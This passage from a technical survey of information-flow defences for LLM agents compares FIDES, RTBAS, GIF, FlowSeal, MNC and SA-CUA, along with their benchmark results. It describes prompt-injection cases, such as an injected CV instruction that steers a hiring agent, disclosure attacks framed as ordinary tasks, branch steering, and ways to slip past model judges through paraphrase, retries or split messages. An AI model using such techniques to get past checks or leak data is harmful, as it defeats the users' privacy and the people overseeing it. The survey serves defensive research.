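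Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues (2024), in *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models*, handle such a case in three steps.

1. The model answers from all the documents, giving an answer y.
2. The system keeps only the documents allowed under a less restrictive label and computes how well the model predicts y from those alone. The measure is perplexity, which rises as the model finds a text less probable. If it rises by no more than a chosen tolerance λ, the system accepts the label.
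3. The model answers again from the remaining documents, and the system returns the new answer with the less restrictive label.

The third step makes the method safe. If the system wrongly decides that a document was unimportant, the new answer may be worse, but it cannot copy anything from that document or follow an instruction in it. Costa and colleagues say the method is compatible with FIDES, but they left it out for simplicity. A small implicit flow remains, because the dropped documents can still affect which label the system chooses. With only two labels, that choice reveals at most one bit per answer.

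Siddiqui and colleagues tested their method on 20 agent conversations where a better label was possible. With the smaller of two Llama-2 models, the method found the better label in 17 of them, while asking the same model which documents it had used worked in only 9. On questions about pairs of news articles, the method improved the label in about 57 per cent of the cases where this was possible. In about 23 per cent of the cases where it relaxed a label, it had dropped a document that the correct answer needed. Those errors made the answers worse but did not make the labels unsafe.

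In *RTBAS* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a screener estimates which parts of the conversation the agent's next step needs. The screener is either a model judge or a small network trained on the attention patterns of a separate open model. The system joins the labels of those parts and masks everything whose label is more restrictive than the result before the agent chooses its next tool call. If the joined label breaks the tool's policy, the system asks the user. A mistaken screener can therefore hide something the agent needs or cause an unnecessary question, but it cannot let masked text through.

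On AgentDojo, RTBAS blocked every attack that violated the stated policy, and its loss in completed tasks was less than 2 per cent compared with an undefended agent under attack. Without attacks, the loss was 10 per cent with the model judge and 7.4 per cent with the attention network. In 37 privacy tests, Zhong and colleagues found that unnecessary confirmations fell from 30 per cent when the system asked about every call to about 8 per cent with the model judge. The judge roughly doubled the time and cost of AgentDojo's banking tasks.

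### Measuring influence in bits

RTBAS treats each part of the conversation as either relevant or irrelevant. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests graded labels instead, which would record how much information an output carries about each input. *GIF* (Štorek, Holzer and colleagues, 2026) provides a measure of this, called Geometric Information Flow.

Their main example is an agent that screens job applicants. Its trusted instructions require five years of professional experience in Python and machine learning. One applicant has two years of JavaScript and some Python, but the CV contains an injected instruction to recommend the applicant at a salary of $200,000, and the agent does so. GIF estimates the flow from each part of the prompt into the recommendation:

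| Part of the prompt | Estimated flow |
|---|---|
| Injected instruction in the CV | 82 bits |
| Trusted hiring criteria | 27 bits |
| Remaining neutral text | 16 bits |

The injected text has about three times as much measured influence on the decision as the criteria that should have determined it. A policy can treat this as a violation, because the applicant's text should not control the decision.

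GIF obtains such figures by measuring how the model's output responds to a slight change in a span of the prompt. The model represents each token, a word or piece of a word, as a list of numbers called an embedding. GIF leaves the words unchanged and adds small random noise U to the embeddings in the span, keeping the rest of the prompt fixed. The noise is Gaussian, with variance τ in each coordinate. GIF defines the flow as the mutual information I(U; Y), the average amount that the model's next token Y reveals about U. The flow is zero if the noise doesn't affect the next token's probabilities.

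Computing this exactly would mean averaging the model's output over all possible noise. Štorek and colleagues instead approximate the model near the actual prompt by a simpler channel, for which the mutual information has a known formula. The approximation combines three matrices:

- J, the Jacobian, gives the change in the model's internal state for a small change in the span's embeddings;
- W converts that internal state into a score for each possible next token;
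- F = diag(p) − ppᵀ gives the effect of a change in those scores on the probabilities p.

Together they form M = JᵀWᵀFWJ. For a small change u in the embeddings, uᵀMu measures how far the output distribution moves. The GIF score is then

GIF = ½ log det(I + τM) = ½ Σ log(1 + τλᵢ),

where I is the identity matrix and the λᵢ are the eigenvalues of M, which measure the output's sensitivity in independent directions. As an invented example, let τ = 1 and suppose that one eigenvalue is 3 and the rest are zero. With logarithms to base 2, the score is ½ log₂ 4 = 1 bit. A second direction with the same sensitivity would raise it to 2 bits, and directions that do not affect the output add nothing.

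Computing M in full would take thousands of backward passes through a large model. The system instead estimates the trace of M from a few random probes, because (τ/2) tr M is always at least as large as the GIF score in natural-log units. In a test on 150 tokens from agents' tool calls, even the roughest estimate ranked the source tokens in almost the same order as the exact calculation (rank correlation 0.96).

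### From scores to a decision

Proper influence can also produce a high score. If the CV had truthfully listed eight years of Python, the recommendation should have depended heavily on that line, even though the applicant wrote it. GIF can find the influential text, but something else must decide whether the influence is acceptable.

Štorek and colleagues tested these two tasks separately, on runs by six open-weight models with 8 to 120 billion parameters. AgentDojo and a second benchmark, MSB, supplied prompt injections, and AgentDAM tested whether web agents disclose private information. In the first test, the researchers counted how many of the highest-scoring tokens for each tool call belonged to the injected or private text. They used AUROC to measure how well this count separated runs with a violation from runs without one. AUROC is the chance that a random run with a violation ranks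 above a random run without one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

With the top 50 tokens, GIF averaged 0.91 on AgentDojo, 0.92 on MSB and 0.75 on AgentDAM. A reimplementation of RTBAS's attention method scored 0.84, 0.76 and 0.57. GPT-5.5 was asked to identify the influential tokens in a sample of the runs. It averaged about 0.78 across five cutoffs, compared with 0.87 for GIF, and cost $147.90 per model tested, compared with $15.98 for GIF. The results varied by model. On the AgentDojo runs of Gemma 4 31B, the attention method scored 0.94 and GIF scored 0.80. The test relied on the benchmarks' records of which tokens were injected or private, which a deployed system would not have.

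In the second test, which is closer to a working gate, the system highlights the one to three spans that most influenced a proposed action and gives them to a model judge, along with the user's task and the action. Štorek and colleagues call this judge a declassifier, although it also decides whether untrusted text may influence an action. Across the models and benchmarks, judges given the highlighted spans had 0.97 to 1.22 times the detection quality of the same judges reading the whole run.

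The smallest judge, Qwen 3 8B, improved most. Its F1, a score that combines false alarms and missed violations, rose by 9 to 12 per cent, and its F2, which gives more weight to misses, rose by up to 17 per cent on average. With three highlighted spans, it could match GPT-5.5 on AgentDojo and MSB at less than an eightieth of the running cost. On those benchmarks, judges shown one span used 63 to 73 per cent fewer tokens than judges given everything. The saving was only about a fifth on AgentDAM, where the runs contained less irrelevant history to remove.

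GIF needs access to a model's internal calculations, which companies rarely give for hosted models. The researchers computed the scores with a much smaller model, Qwen 3 0.6B, on runs produced by Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 120B. No detection measure changed by more than 0.9 percentage points, even though GPT-OSS 120B is 200 times larger than the scoring model and from a different family. This suggests that a small open model could supply the scores for a hosted agent, although both models that produced the runs were open.

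In one AgentDojo run, the agent sent an email to an attacker's address but left out the text the attacker had asked for, so the benchmark counted the attack as a failure. GIF traced 31 per cent of the information in the address to the injected text, which is more useful for deciding whether the email should have been sent.

### What the proof covers

Štorek and colleagues checked their mathematics in the proof checker Lean. The main theorem states that

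I(U; Y) ≤ GIF + o(τ) as τ → 0.

The last term is an error that shrinks faster than τ. For sufficiently small noise, GIF therefore understates the true flow by at most this error. The theorem covers one prompt, one span and one next token, and it assumes that the model's internal state responds almost linearly to small changes near that prompt.

An attacker can replace an honest sentence with an instruction, which moves the embeddings a long way, and the theorem gives no bound on the effect of such a large change. The theorem also gives no error size for any particular τ and does not cover influence that builds up over many tokens or several tool calls. The 82 bits in the hiring example cannot be the true flow into a single token, since a choice among 131,072 possible tokens carries at most 17 bits. The figure is more useful for comparing parts of the prompt than as a limit on what leaked.

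When a model is confident, an instruction can have little local influence on its output and still control it. Suppose an injected instruction leaves two possible next tokens. The matrix F is then proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability of the first token. This product is 0.25 at p = 0.5 but about 0.001 at p = 0.999. With J and W unchanged, the measured flow falls about 250-fold, although the instruction may have determined the answer completely. The theorem still holds, because a small change to the instruction would have little effect. Ranking the spans avoids part of the problem, since F is the same for every span that feeds into a given token.

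The proof also assumes, based on earlier work, that the trace estimate is accurate. It does not cover the use of a small model's scores for a larger one, or the judge's decision. The judge reads the highlighted text, so its verdict is as untrusted as that text.

GIF's tests also lack the protection that Siddiqui and colleagues get from their third step. The agent has already chosen its action from the whole prompt, and the system does not rerun it without the low-scoring text. If GIF scores an injected instruction too low, the instruction may never reach the judge, and the action it caused can go ahead. A designer could instead use the scores to choose which text to mask and then rerun the agent. Text scored too low would then be masked, so the agent would lose some useful context, but an injected instruction in that text could no longer affect the action.

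## A model as the release check on private data

The judges in the GIF tests read whichever text had most influenced an action. A release check on private data can instead compare the outgoing message directly with the protected records. Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026), in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, built such a check, called FlowSeal. They designed it because written consent procedures fail if the model following them doesn't notice that they apply.

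### A consent procedure the model has to recognise

Zhang and Yang (2025), in *Searching for Privacy Risks in LLM Agents via Simulation*, used automated search to develop a procedure for an agent that holds private data. They simulated three agents: one supplies private facts, a second holds them, and a third tries to obtain them without permission. A language model studied the conversations with the worst leaks and rewrote the attacker's instructions, then the defender's, and continued to alternate between them. An early defence required only the owner's confirmation. The defences were tested against the strongest attacks on 100 scenarios outside the search, using a leak score that reflects both how many facts leak and how early. The early defence scored 32.4 per cent, and the stricter procedure that the search found next scored 4.9 per cent.

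The stricter procedure has two states. When a request for information arrives, the agent checks the sender's identity and asks the data's owner for consent. It then waits for a reply from their authenticated account, and shares the data or refuses accordingly. For instance, Dana's assistant would have to hear from Dana's own account before telling Rudi anything from the planning file. The procedure is written in plain language in the agent's prompt, and no code enforces it.

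The procedure starts only if the model recognises a request for information. Shim and colleagues devised three attacks that present the disclosure as part of an ordinary task, so that the model doesn't connect it with the consent rules. They ran 105 scenarios three times each, with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the agent, and measured the share of private items that leaked. The new attacks obtained between 43.8 and 75.6 per cent of the items, compared with 1.9 and 3.0 per cent for two earlier attacks. In one run, the model reasoned that the task "doesn't seem to require the consent state machine".

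The more elaborate two-state procedure leaked more than the simpler confirmation rule under all three new attacks, and another round of search lowered the leak rates by only a few percentage points. Each round had improved how the model responded after it recognised a request.

### How FlowSeal decides

FlowSeal moves the decision to apply the check out of the model and into code. In Dana's case, it would work as follows.

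1. Dana, or a program that reads the access settings of her files, registers the planning file as a protected record, with its owner, its text and the people allowed to receive it.
2. A tracker marks every registered record as tainted from the start, and scans whatever the assistant reads for more of them. A summary of two records inherits the restrictions of both.
3. The assistant proposes to send Rudi a reply. An interceptor, which is ordinary code between the model and its tools, stops the call and extracts the recipient and the text.
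4. If Rudi is on Dana's trusted list, the message goes out, and if he is on her blocked list, it doesn't. For anyone else, the interceptor looks up which tainted records that person may not receive. If there are none, it sends the message.
5. Otherwise, a separate model receives the text of those records and the proposed message, and nothing else. It answers with one word, SAFE or BLOCKED.

With c for the content, d for the destination and ℓ for a label, the condition for release is

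ℓ(c) ⊑ ℓ(d) or declassify(c, d) = SAFE.

The function declassify is the separate model, instructed to answer BLOCKED if the message reveals, confirms, denies, paraphrases or summarises anything in a protected record. A reply that gives Rudi the publication date should fail, even if Dana would gladly tell him. A reply that thanks him for his interest should pass, although it carries the planning file's label because the assistant has read the file. The function relieves label creep by clearing messages that contain no secret and, despite its name, never decides that a secret may be released.

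To declassify data, the agent can request access to particular records for a particular recipient, and FlowSeal asks the owner to approve the request. The formal definition limits an approval to the records in the request. The published algorithm, however, adds the recipient to the trusted list and allows every message to a trusted recipient before checking any records, so a developer who follows it has to keep one approval from releasing other records too.

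### Leakage and completed work

Shim and colleagues compared FlowSeal with five prompt-based defences. The leak columns give the percentage of private items leaked in the 105 scenarios. The last column gives the percentage of harmless tasks completed, such as offering general advice without using anything private.

| Defence | Two earlier attacks | Three new attacks | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
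| Rule requiring confirmation | 3.4–3.6 | 13.3–54.7 | 75.9 |
| Two-state consent procedure | 1.9–3.0 | 43.8–75.6 | 44.7 |
| Procedure after one more search | 1.2–1.7 | 39.7–69.7 | 60.7 |
| General privacy prompt | 14.3–32.5 | 43.8–89.9 | 56.8 |
| Model that screens outgoing messages | 18.6–19.2 | 54.2–63.9 | 25.1 |
| FlowSeal | 0.0–0.3 | 0.5–2.3 | 72.4 |

They also converted 378 scenarios from PrivacyLens, a benchmark of privacy norms, and 571 from ConVerse, a benchmark of conversations between agents. FlowSeal leaked 0.5 per cent of the items in the first set and 3.3 per cent in the second, its worst result. Changing the agent's model made little difference. Under one of the new attacks, leakage stayed between 0.5 and 1.9 per cent with three models.

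The fifth defence in the table also uses a model to judge outgoing messages, but it leaked more than half of the items under the new attacks and blocked most of the harmless work. Its judge had to decide whether a message broke data-minimisation rules. FlowSeal's judge has a much easier task, because it is given the protected text and only has to decide whether the message draws on it.

The harmless tasks need no private data, so they don't measure how often a release check blocks legitimate sharing. In another test, the recipient had a legitimate reason to ask for the records and the owner would agree if asked. The agent delivered the records in 61 to 67 per cent of cases with the three consent prompts and in 32.7 per cent with FlowSeal. Shim and colleagues attribute FlowSeal's lower rate to the agent's reluctance to ask for consent. But the agent made 0.71 requests per run, so many requests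 probably didn't lead to delivery even though the owner was willing.

A small live test compared FlowSeal with PrivacyChecker, a model judge whose advice the agent may ignore, using real Gmail and Notion accounts and one of the new attacks. PrivacyChecker leaked 34.7 per cent of the items, and FlowSeal leaked none. But the test counted a leak only if a private fact appeared word for word in the shared page, so it would have missed paraphrased facts. Shim and colleagues name paraphrase as the main way that text gets past FlowSeal's judge.

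### What the theorem leaves to the model

Shim and colleagues prove that the agent cannot write content derived from a protected record to an outside recipient unless declassify(c, d) wrongly returns SAFE. Anything the agent composes after reading a protected record is tainted, and every write passes through the interceptor, so a tainted message can reach an outsider only if declassify returns SAFE.

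The theorem reduces a question about everything the agent might do to a question about one component's miss rate, the share of messages it should block but lets through. It sets no limit on that rate, so the judge has to be tested. Shim and colleagues switched off parts of FlowSeal under one of the new attacks, with these results in per cent:

| Version | Private items leaked | Harmless tasks completed |
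|---|---|---|
| Complete system | 0.5 | 72.4 |
| Judge always answers SAFE | 24.9 | 79.4 |
| Judge always answers BLOCKED | 1.3 | 0.0 |
| No interceptor | 28.4 | 81.2 |
| Agent not told about the rules | 8.8 | 74.4 |

With a judge that always answers SAFE, a quarter of the items leaked, compared with 0.5 per cent in the complete system, so the model's verdicts prevent most of the leaks that remain once the agent knows the rules. With a judge that always answers BLOCKED, the theorem's exception cannot arise, and the owners in these runs never gave consent, yet 1.3 per cent of the items still counted as leaked. Either they left by a route the theorem doesn't cover, or the grading was wrong. Because this rate is higher than the complete system's, differences of about one percentage point mean little here.

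The last row is the most worrying, because leakage rose from 0.5 to 8.8 per cent without the instructions to the agent. Shim and colleagues describe these instructions as not critical for security, since the interceptor blocks a leak whether or not the agent cooperates. But without them the agent probably puts more private material into its drafts, and the judge misses some of it. For an agent that an attacker has thoroughly misled, 8.8 per cent may be the better estimate of leakage.

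Blocked agents also try again. In one run, the agent made its draft vaguer and submitted it to an optional checking tool that uses the same model judge as the interceptor. The tool returned SAFE. When the agent then tried to write the draft to the shared page, the interceptor returned BLOCKED. The second check prevented the leak, but if a judge's verdicts on the same draft can vary, more retries make a leak more likely. In a hypothetical case where a judge misses 2 per cent of bad drafts and its errors are independent, five attempts give a 1 − 0.98⁵ = 9.6 per cent chance of a leak.

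The theorem also covers only registered records. In one ConVerse run, FlowSeal released a health detail that was missing from the register, so the judge had nothing to compare it with.

Isolation keeps the outsider's messages away from the judge, but the judge still reads the agent's draft reply, which Rudi can influence by what he asks for. The verdict therefore depends partly on his words, and the regress described earlier applies. Shim and colleagues exclude prompt injection from their threat model, and the attacks they tested were designed to mislead the agent, not the judge. They acknowledge that a fact spread over several messages might pass if each message looks harmless alone. The low leak rates are good evidence that the check stops attackers who don't know the judge is there, but much weaker evidence that it would stop those who do.

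A model, DeepSeek-R1, also graded whether a private item had leaked. Replacing it with two other models changed FlowSeal's leak rate from 0.5 per cent to 1.0 and 0.8. This is reassuring about the large gap between FlowSeal and the prompts, but less so about FlowSeal's small remaining leak rate, since the grader may miss the same paraphrases as the judge and count them as no leak. Zhang and Yang, whose grading instructions Shim and colleagues reused, found that their own grader disagreed with human annotators on 1.5 per cent of 200 actions, which is higher than several of FlowSeal's reported leak rates.

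A system depends less on a model's judgment if the model can refuse a release but never allow one. In *Agent libOS* (2026), a runtime system for agents, classifiers can veto a release or refer it to someone else, but permission comes from an exact, single-use approval tied to the sender, the destination, the content and the versions of the sources. If a classifier misses a problem, one safeguard fails, but the release still needs that approval. However, a classifier that cannot allow releases cannot relieve label creep, the problem FlowSeal uses its classifier to address.

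### A mistaken account of FIDES

In the FIDES design that Costa and colleagues published, the language model proposes a tool call, and the program that runs the agent compares the call's labels with the policy and aborts if they don't satisfy it. Shim and colleagues instead write that the model performs all the policy enforcement in FIDES, which would leave it open to their attacks. Microsoft released FIDES in May 2026 as middleware, code that sits between an agent and its tools and carries the labels automatically.

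With the reader labels described earlier, FIDES stops the model from sending the planning file's contents to Rudi, however it interprets the task. The attacks could still leak some information through implicit flows, which FIDES does not restrict. Nobody has measured how much, because Shim and colleagues left FIDES out of their tests, citing its different purpose and the difficulty of connecting it to their benchmark.

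The two systems also handle a harmless message from a tainted context differently. FIDES has no judge to declare the message safe, so it must either keep the secret out of the planner's context or refuse the message. When FlowSeal's judge refused everything, no harmless task succeeded, which shows how much a system without a judge depends on keeping secrets out of the planner's context.

### What a refusal gives away

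Even a correct refusal can disclose a secret. Suppose Dana has paid three authors confidential advances, and a program answers questions about the advances unless the answer would reveal what any one author received. Someone who knows that the advances total 15,000 pounds asks for the largest. If it is more than 5,000, the program gives the amount, because the answer doesn't show which author received it. If it is exactly 5,000, all three must be 5,000, so the program refuses. Because it refuses only in that case, the refusal reveals all three advances.

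Database researchers solved this with simulatable auditing, in which the program decides whether to refuse from the questions and its earlier answers, without looking at the secret values. Anyone could predict the refusal from the same information, so it reveals nothing new. *Query Auditing*, a set of lecture slides from the University of Texas at Austin, presents the method's refusals as provably leaking nothing about the data. In the example, the program would refuse to name the largest advance whatever its size.

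FlowSeal's judge can't meet this condition because it reads the secrets to reach its verdict. It answers with one word and no explanation, which limits what each verdict can reveal to one bit, but the agent sees that bit and may pass it on in its next message. A rule that checks only labels does better because its refusals depend on the data's source and permitted readers, not on its content.

The agent may also learn something from a refused attempt to read data. *Causality Laundering* (Chinaei, 2026) describes an agent that tries to open a salary record and is refused. The agent may now know that the record exists and is protected, and it can mention this in a later message to an outsider. Ordinary taint tracking does not link the refusal to the message because the refused call returned no data to label.

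Chinaei's remedy is a monitor that records each refusal as an event and links it to the agent's next tool call. The monitor blocks any call it can trace back to a refusal. Chinaei tested it on three hand-built scenarios, one about refusals and two about other gaps in tracking. It stopped all three attacks, while a simpler monitor that only looked for values in the agent's history stopped none. Each check took less than a millisecond. Chinaei did not test the monitor with a frontier model or measure false alarms.

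The monitor cannot see inside the model, so it treats the call after a refusal as suspect merely because it comes next, and a patient attacker could wait one call longer. In the published algorithm, the blocked second call also counts as a refusal and is linked to the third, so one refusal could halt the rest of the session. FlowSeal, by contrast, relies on its agents to rewrite a blocked message and try again. A designer who combined the two would have to choose which refusals should make the next call suspect.

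### Choosing from releases written in advance

FlowSeal's judge has to recognise a secret in any wording the agent produces. Minimum-Necessary Communication, the protocol in *MNC* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026), avoids that problem by restricting what the agent can send. The application's developer writes a finite set of possible disclosures for each kind of task, and the system picks one.

A contract governs each disclosure. It names the purpose, the recipient, the fields that may appear, how long the disclosure remains valid, where it may go next and whether the agent may store it in memory. From the set D of candidates, the system selects

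d* = argmin R(d; H, Z), subject to valid(d) = 1 and need(d) = 1.

R is the estimated risk of releasing d, given the earlier disclosures H and the public context Z. The condition valid means that d complies with the contract, and need means that d is enough for the recipient's task. For Rudi's question, the candidates might be the full planning entry, the publication date and the word "spring". The entry breaks the contract because it includes printing costs. "Spring" is the least risky, but it doesn't answer a question about the date, so only the publication date meets both conditions. The risk estimate may come from a model, but a bad estimate can only lead to the release of a different candidate that meets both conditions.

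Xu and colleagues tested the protocol on 200 scenarios from MAGPIE, a benchmark in which agents with private constraints must coordinate. They used three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They measured leakage as the extra accuracy the best of five attackers had in guessing a secret after seeing the agents' internal messages, tool calls and memory as well as the public result. The results below are in per cent, with leakage in percentage points.

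| What the agents share | Tasks completed | Extra accuracy for the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 37.3 | 32.6 |
| Text rewritten by a declassifier, with no contract | 32.5 | 6.3 |
| Only a short receipt | 52.8 | 3.5 |
| A disclosure chosen under a contract | 56.7 | 3.5 |

The protocol completed more tasks than unrestricted sharing, perhaps because small models plan better from one relevant fact than from a long explanation. An idealised system that always sent a short receipt (third row) leaked as little as the protocol, so most of the privacy benefit comes from restricting the form of the message.

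The contract matters after the first delivery. When Xu and colleagues kept the text identical and tested forbidden forwarding, logging, storage and late retrieval, the text-only declassifier allowed 99.9 per cent of the violations and the protocol allowed 0.4 per cent. The first figure was almost certain in advance, because a declassifier that only rewrites text cannot control later use. The protocol's enforcement also works only inside the system, so it can keep the publication date out of the assistant's logs but cannot stop Rudi from forwarding the email.

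The risk from repeated disclosures can add up, so a second version of the protocol keeps a running total of estimated risk and stops disclosing data when the total reaches a set budget. A budget of 0.1 allowed 42.1 per cent of tasks to succeed, with 1.2 points of leakage. A budget of 1.0 raised the success rate to 56.7 per cent and leakage to 4.8 points. Doubling the budget to 2.0 increased leakage but not the success rate.

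The check works only if the author has written a suitable candidate. Xu and colleagues built 400 further cases in which the recipient needs evidence derived from private data, so a bare receipt is not always enough. Unrestricted sharing completed 86.5 per cent of these tasks but exposed forbidden information in 58.4 per cent of cases. The basic protocol reduced exposure to 4.2 per cent, but it completed only 68.4 per cent of tasks and declined to answer in 22.8 per cent of cases. A version with a risk budget and the option of handing the private computation to a trusted broker completed 80.4 per cent with 1.6 per cent exposure, using the broker in 41.6 per cent of cases. Without such a broker, the system must leave the task undone or ask the user.

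## Trusting a value through typed answers and independent evidence

The contracts in MNC limit what an agent can send by making it choose among disclosures that a developer wrote in advance. A system can also limit what an agent receives. If the planner needs information from Rudi's email, the system can restrict the answer to a form too small to hold an instruction, or accept the answer only if it agrees with a source that Rudi did not write. With either method, no model has to decide whether to trust the email.

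### Answers of a fixed type

FIDES takes the first approach. Its planner sends the quarantined model a question and a schema for the answer, such as yes or no. Constrained decoding, which prevents a model from producing any text outside the schema, enforces the form. Costa and colleagues then make the type of the answer part of its label. They order types by how much information each can carry:

bool ⊑ enum["a", "b", "c"] ⊑ string

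The type bool is a yes or no, enum is a choice from a fixed list, and string is free text. A label becomes a pair (ℓ, μ), where ℓ is the security label used so far and μ is the type, and a join combines each part separately. A yes or no taken from Rudi's email has the label ((U, L), bool), while a summary of the email has ((U, L), string). A policy can allow the yes or no, but not the summary, to influence a consequential action.

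The answer stays untrusted, but the policy makes an exception for untrusted data whose type allows few possible values. In practice, this has the same effect as an endorsement. If the source is secret, the same kind of exception serves as a declassification, so a policy could release a yes or no about Dana's planning file but not its text.

One of Costa and colleagues' examples is a request to check the three latest emails for a meeting invitation and, if there is one, add it to the calendar.

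1. The planner fetches the emails, which the system stores as variables.
2. The quarantined model reads them and answers yes or no to the question of whether they contain an invitation.
3. The planner reads that answer and decides whether to continue.
4. If the answer is yes, the quarantined model extracts the date, time and participants into another variable.
5. The planner passes this variable, unread, to the calendar tool.

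Step 3 breaks the strict rule that only trusted data may influence the choice of tool call. Costa and colleagues accept this because a yes-or-no answer is unlikely to carry an injection on its own.

*Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) describes three agents that apply the same principle by letting only numbers, yes-or-no answers and choices from a fixed list reach the planner. In the shopping agent, the quarantined model gives each customer review two scores from 0 to 10, for how strongly it supports the product and how relevant it is. The planner sees only the median scores and the number of reviews. In the bug-fixing agent, the planner writes three repair plans from a bug category, some file numbers and some line ranges, without reading the bug report. A judge that has read the report then returns the number of the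 best plan. None of the injected instructions tested in the paper succeeded against any of the three agents.

### What a limit in bits does and does not restrict

As with the email categories in LLMbda, a choice among k options passes at most log₂ k bits.

| Answer | Possible values | Capacity in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 2 | 1 |
| One of eight categories | 8 | 3 |
| Two scores from 0 to 10 | 121 | 6.9 |
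| A date within ten years | about 3,650 | 11.8 |
| A 64-bit whole number | 2⁶⁴ | 64 |
| 100 characters from an alphabet of 64 | 64¹⁰⁰ | 600 |

When a planner asks several questions, the numbers of possible values multiply, so the bits add. Ten yes-or-no answers can select among 2¹⁰ = 1,024 branches of a plan. Twenty reviews scored separately would pass up to 138 bits, whereas their two medians pass fewer than 9. A number also needs a set range to count as a small type, since 64 bits can hold eight characters of text. Jacob and colleagues therefore cap the length of any list, so that an attacker cannot spell out a message in numbers.

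Repetition matters just as much for secrets. If Dana's printing cost is a whole number of pounds below 16,384, fourteen answers to questions of the form "is it more than this?" reveal it exactly. Garby and colleagues found a similar weakness in CaMeL, which tracks labels inside its interpreter but runs that interpreter in an ordinary retry loop. Each attempt reveals one bit, which is whether the policy blocked it. A program that keeps retrying can extract a whole secret, so limiting how much each answer reveals protects little without also limiting the number of answers.

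Even a strict total measures only how many branches an attacker can reach, not how much damage each could do. Choosing among 1,024 colours for a newsletter takes ten bits and harms nobody, while choosing between "do nothing" and "pay the invoice" takes one bit and can spend the user's money. In another of Costa and colleagues' examples, a user asks the agent to look at a hotel's reviews and book a room if its rating is above 4. The quarantined model returns "true", and the agent books the room. Anyone who can plant text in those reviews and flip that answer controls whether the agent makes the booking.

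*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapts the two-model design to computer-use agents, which read the screen and operate a mouse and keyboard. The planner writes a complete program before any untrusted content appears, with branches for whatever the agent may find. A fake button on a web page can make the model that reads the screen report something false, and the program then follows a branch that the planner wrote but the attacker prefers. The paper calls this branch steering. Defences against injected commands don't stop it, because the attacker doesn't inject any.

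*Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues, 2026) measured how often branch steering attacks work. The attacks succeeded in 94.4 per cent of cases against an ordinary agent and in 89.5 per cent against a two-model agent, so separating the planner from the untrusted text gave almost no protection. The paper's own design, COBRA, fixes in advance which sites, tools and values each branch may use. It stopped all 199 attacks in the full benchmark and kept 97 per cent of the two-model agent's performance on harmless tasks. The absence of successful attacks partly reflects the scoring, which counts an attack as successful only if the action breaks the limits in force at that point. Steering COBRA from one permitted action to another does not count.

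Typed answers also don't fix the problem that Dana's missing address exposed in the two-model design, because a wrong value of the right type still passes. A schema for email addresses accepts an impostor's address. In the meeting example, whoever wrote the invitation also chooses the date and the participants. Jacob and colleagues place false or misleading inputs outside their threat model. A fake review that calls a good product useless would get a low score, as intended, and enough such reviews would move the median.

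Published tests of FIDES do not show how much these gaps matter in practice. Costa and colleagues left constrained decoding out of their evaluation because most AgentDojo tasks do not need it. The absence of successful attacks is therefore evidence that the label checks work, but not that typed answers do. Yet they classify 44 per cent of the banking tasks and 43 per cent of the Slack tasks as not data-independent, the kind of task for which they proposed typed answers. In Microsoft's released version, everything the quarantined model outputs remains untrusted, and developers can choose to refer blocked actions to a person.

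### Comparing a value with an independent expectation

SA-CUA, the computer-use agent that Seip and colleagues published in October 2026, handles the one-bit problem differently. It refuses yes-or-no answers because there is hardly any way to verify a bare "yes". A package name holds far more information, but the system can look it up. In SA-CUA, a value's type determines which evidence can verify it, but does not make the value any more trusted.

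SA-CUA's planner receives a screenshot in which fixed rules have blacked out everything not identified as trusted. A quarantined model receives the whole screen and returns values of a requested type. The planner may pass such a value to the user, but it cannot read the value or use it in a consequential action until the system endorses it. The endorsement has to be robust, so the value can influence the check only by matching or failing to match.

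Suppose a user asks the agent to install a Python package that prints coloured text in the terminal, and points it to a forum thread. The correct package is termcolor.

1. The quarantined model reads the thread and extracts a package name. The planner receives a variable whose contents it cannot see.
2. The planner requests endorsement and states what the package should do.
3. A model that has seen neither the thread nor the extracted name answers the question from memory: which Python package prints coloured text?
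4. Ordinary code puts both names into a standard form and tests whether they are equal.
5. If they are, the name becomes trusted and the planner can read and install it. If they differ, the name stays untrusted and the planner has to try other evidence or give up.

If an attacker replaces termcolor with another name, step 4 fails. The attacker can't change the answer in step 3 by writing anything in the thread, because the model that gives that answer never reads the thread.

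The planner can also write down several acceptable answers beforehand, in this case five packages, and let the thread choose among them. Other values need other evidence:

| Evidence | What the code checks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The user's instruction | The value appears in it as a complete term | An email address the user typed |
| A model's memory | A model that has not seen the value gives the same answer | termcolor |
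| A list of candidates | The value is one that the planner wrote down beforehand | Five packages for coloured text |
| Form alone | The value has the required form and the task leaves the choice open | A version number |
| A curated registry | Only trusted maintainers can add names, and the name is there | A program in Ubuntu's archive |
| An official listing | The value appears in a list on an approved site | A release of Node.js |
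| A fresh lookup | A model that has not been told the value finds the same one on an approved site | A code repository |
| A contact book | The address or username matches a stored entry | A colleague's email address |

Several restrictions keep the attacker from choosing the evidence. The search terms for a lookup must come from trusted text, and the address of an official listing must include a word from the user's task. Finding a name in an open registry such as PyPI, the Python package registry, proves nothing, because anyone can add a name there. Endorsing a sender does not endorse the message. SA-CUA uncovers the sender's name in the inbox but leaves the message text hidden.

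These kinds of evidence differ greatly in strength, which can be measured by how much choice each leaves an attacker. With a single expected value, he can only make the check fail. With five candidates, he has log₂ 5 ≈ 2.3 bits of choice. If the check accepted any package in a curated archive of 60,000, he would have nearly 16 bits. All of those packages would be genuine software, but most would not be what the user wanted. If only the value's form were checked, he could choose an old version with known flaws. SA-CUA also accepts a choice among options that the planner wrote, so a page can still steer the agent between them, and safety depends on the planner listing only acceptable ones.

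### Shell commands

A forum answer often consists of a command to paste into a terminal. No simple type can separate good commands from bad ones, because any set of characters that permits an installation command also permits one that deletes a file. SA-CUA therefore uses a parser to split the command into its program, options and arguments, and a grammar for each known program gives every argument a type. The parser rejects loops, unknown programs and commands nested inside other commands.

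The system then works out what the command can do, such as downloading files or stopping a service, and compares this with the capabilities that the planner declared for the task. A command that stays within those capabilities can pass if it is a standard operation whose arguments the user named, if it is a single command in which each argument passes its own check, or if a page on an approved site contains a command with the same components. In each case, the system rebuilds the command from its parts, runs the rebuilt version, and discards the original text.

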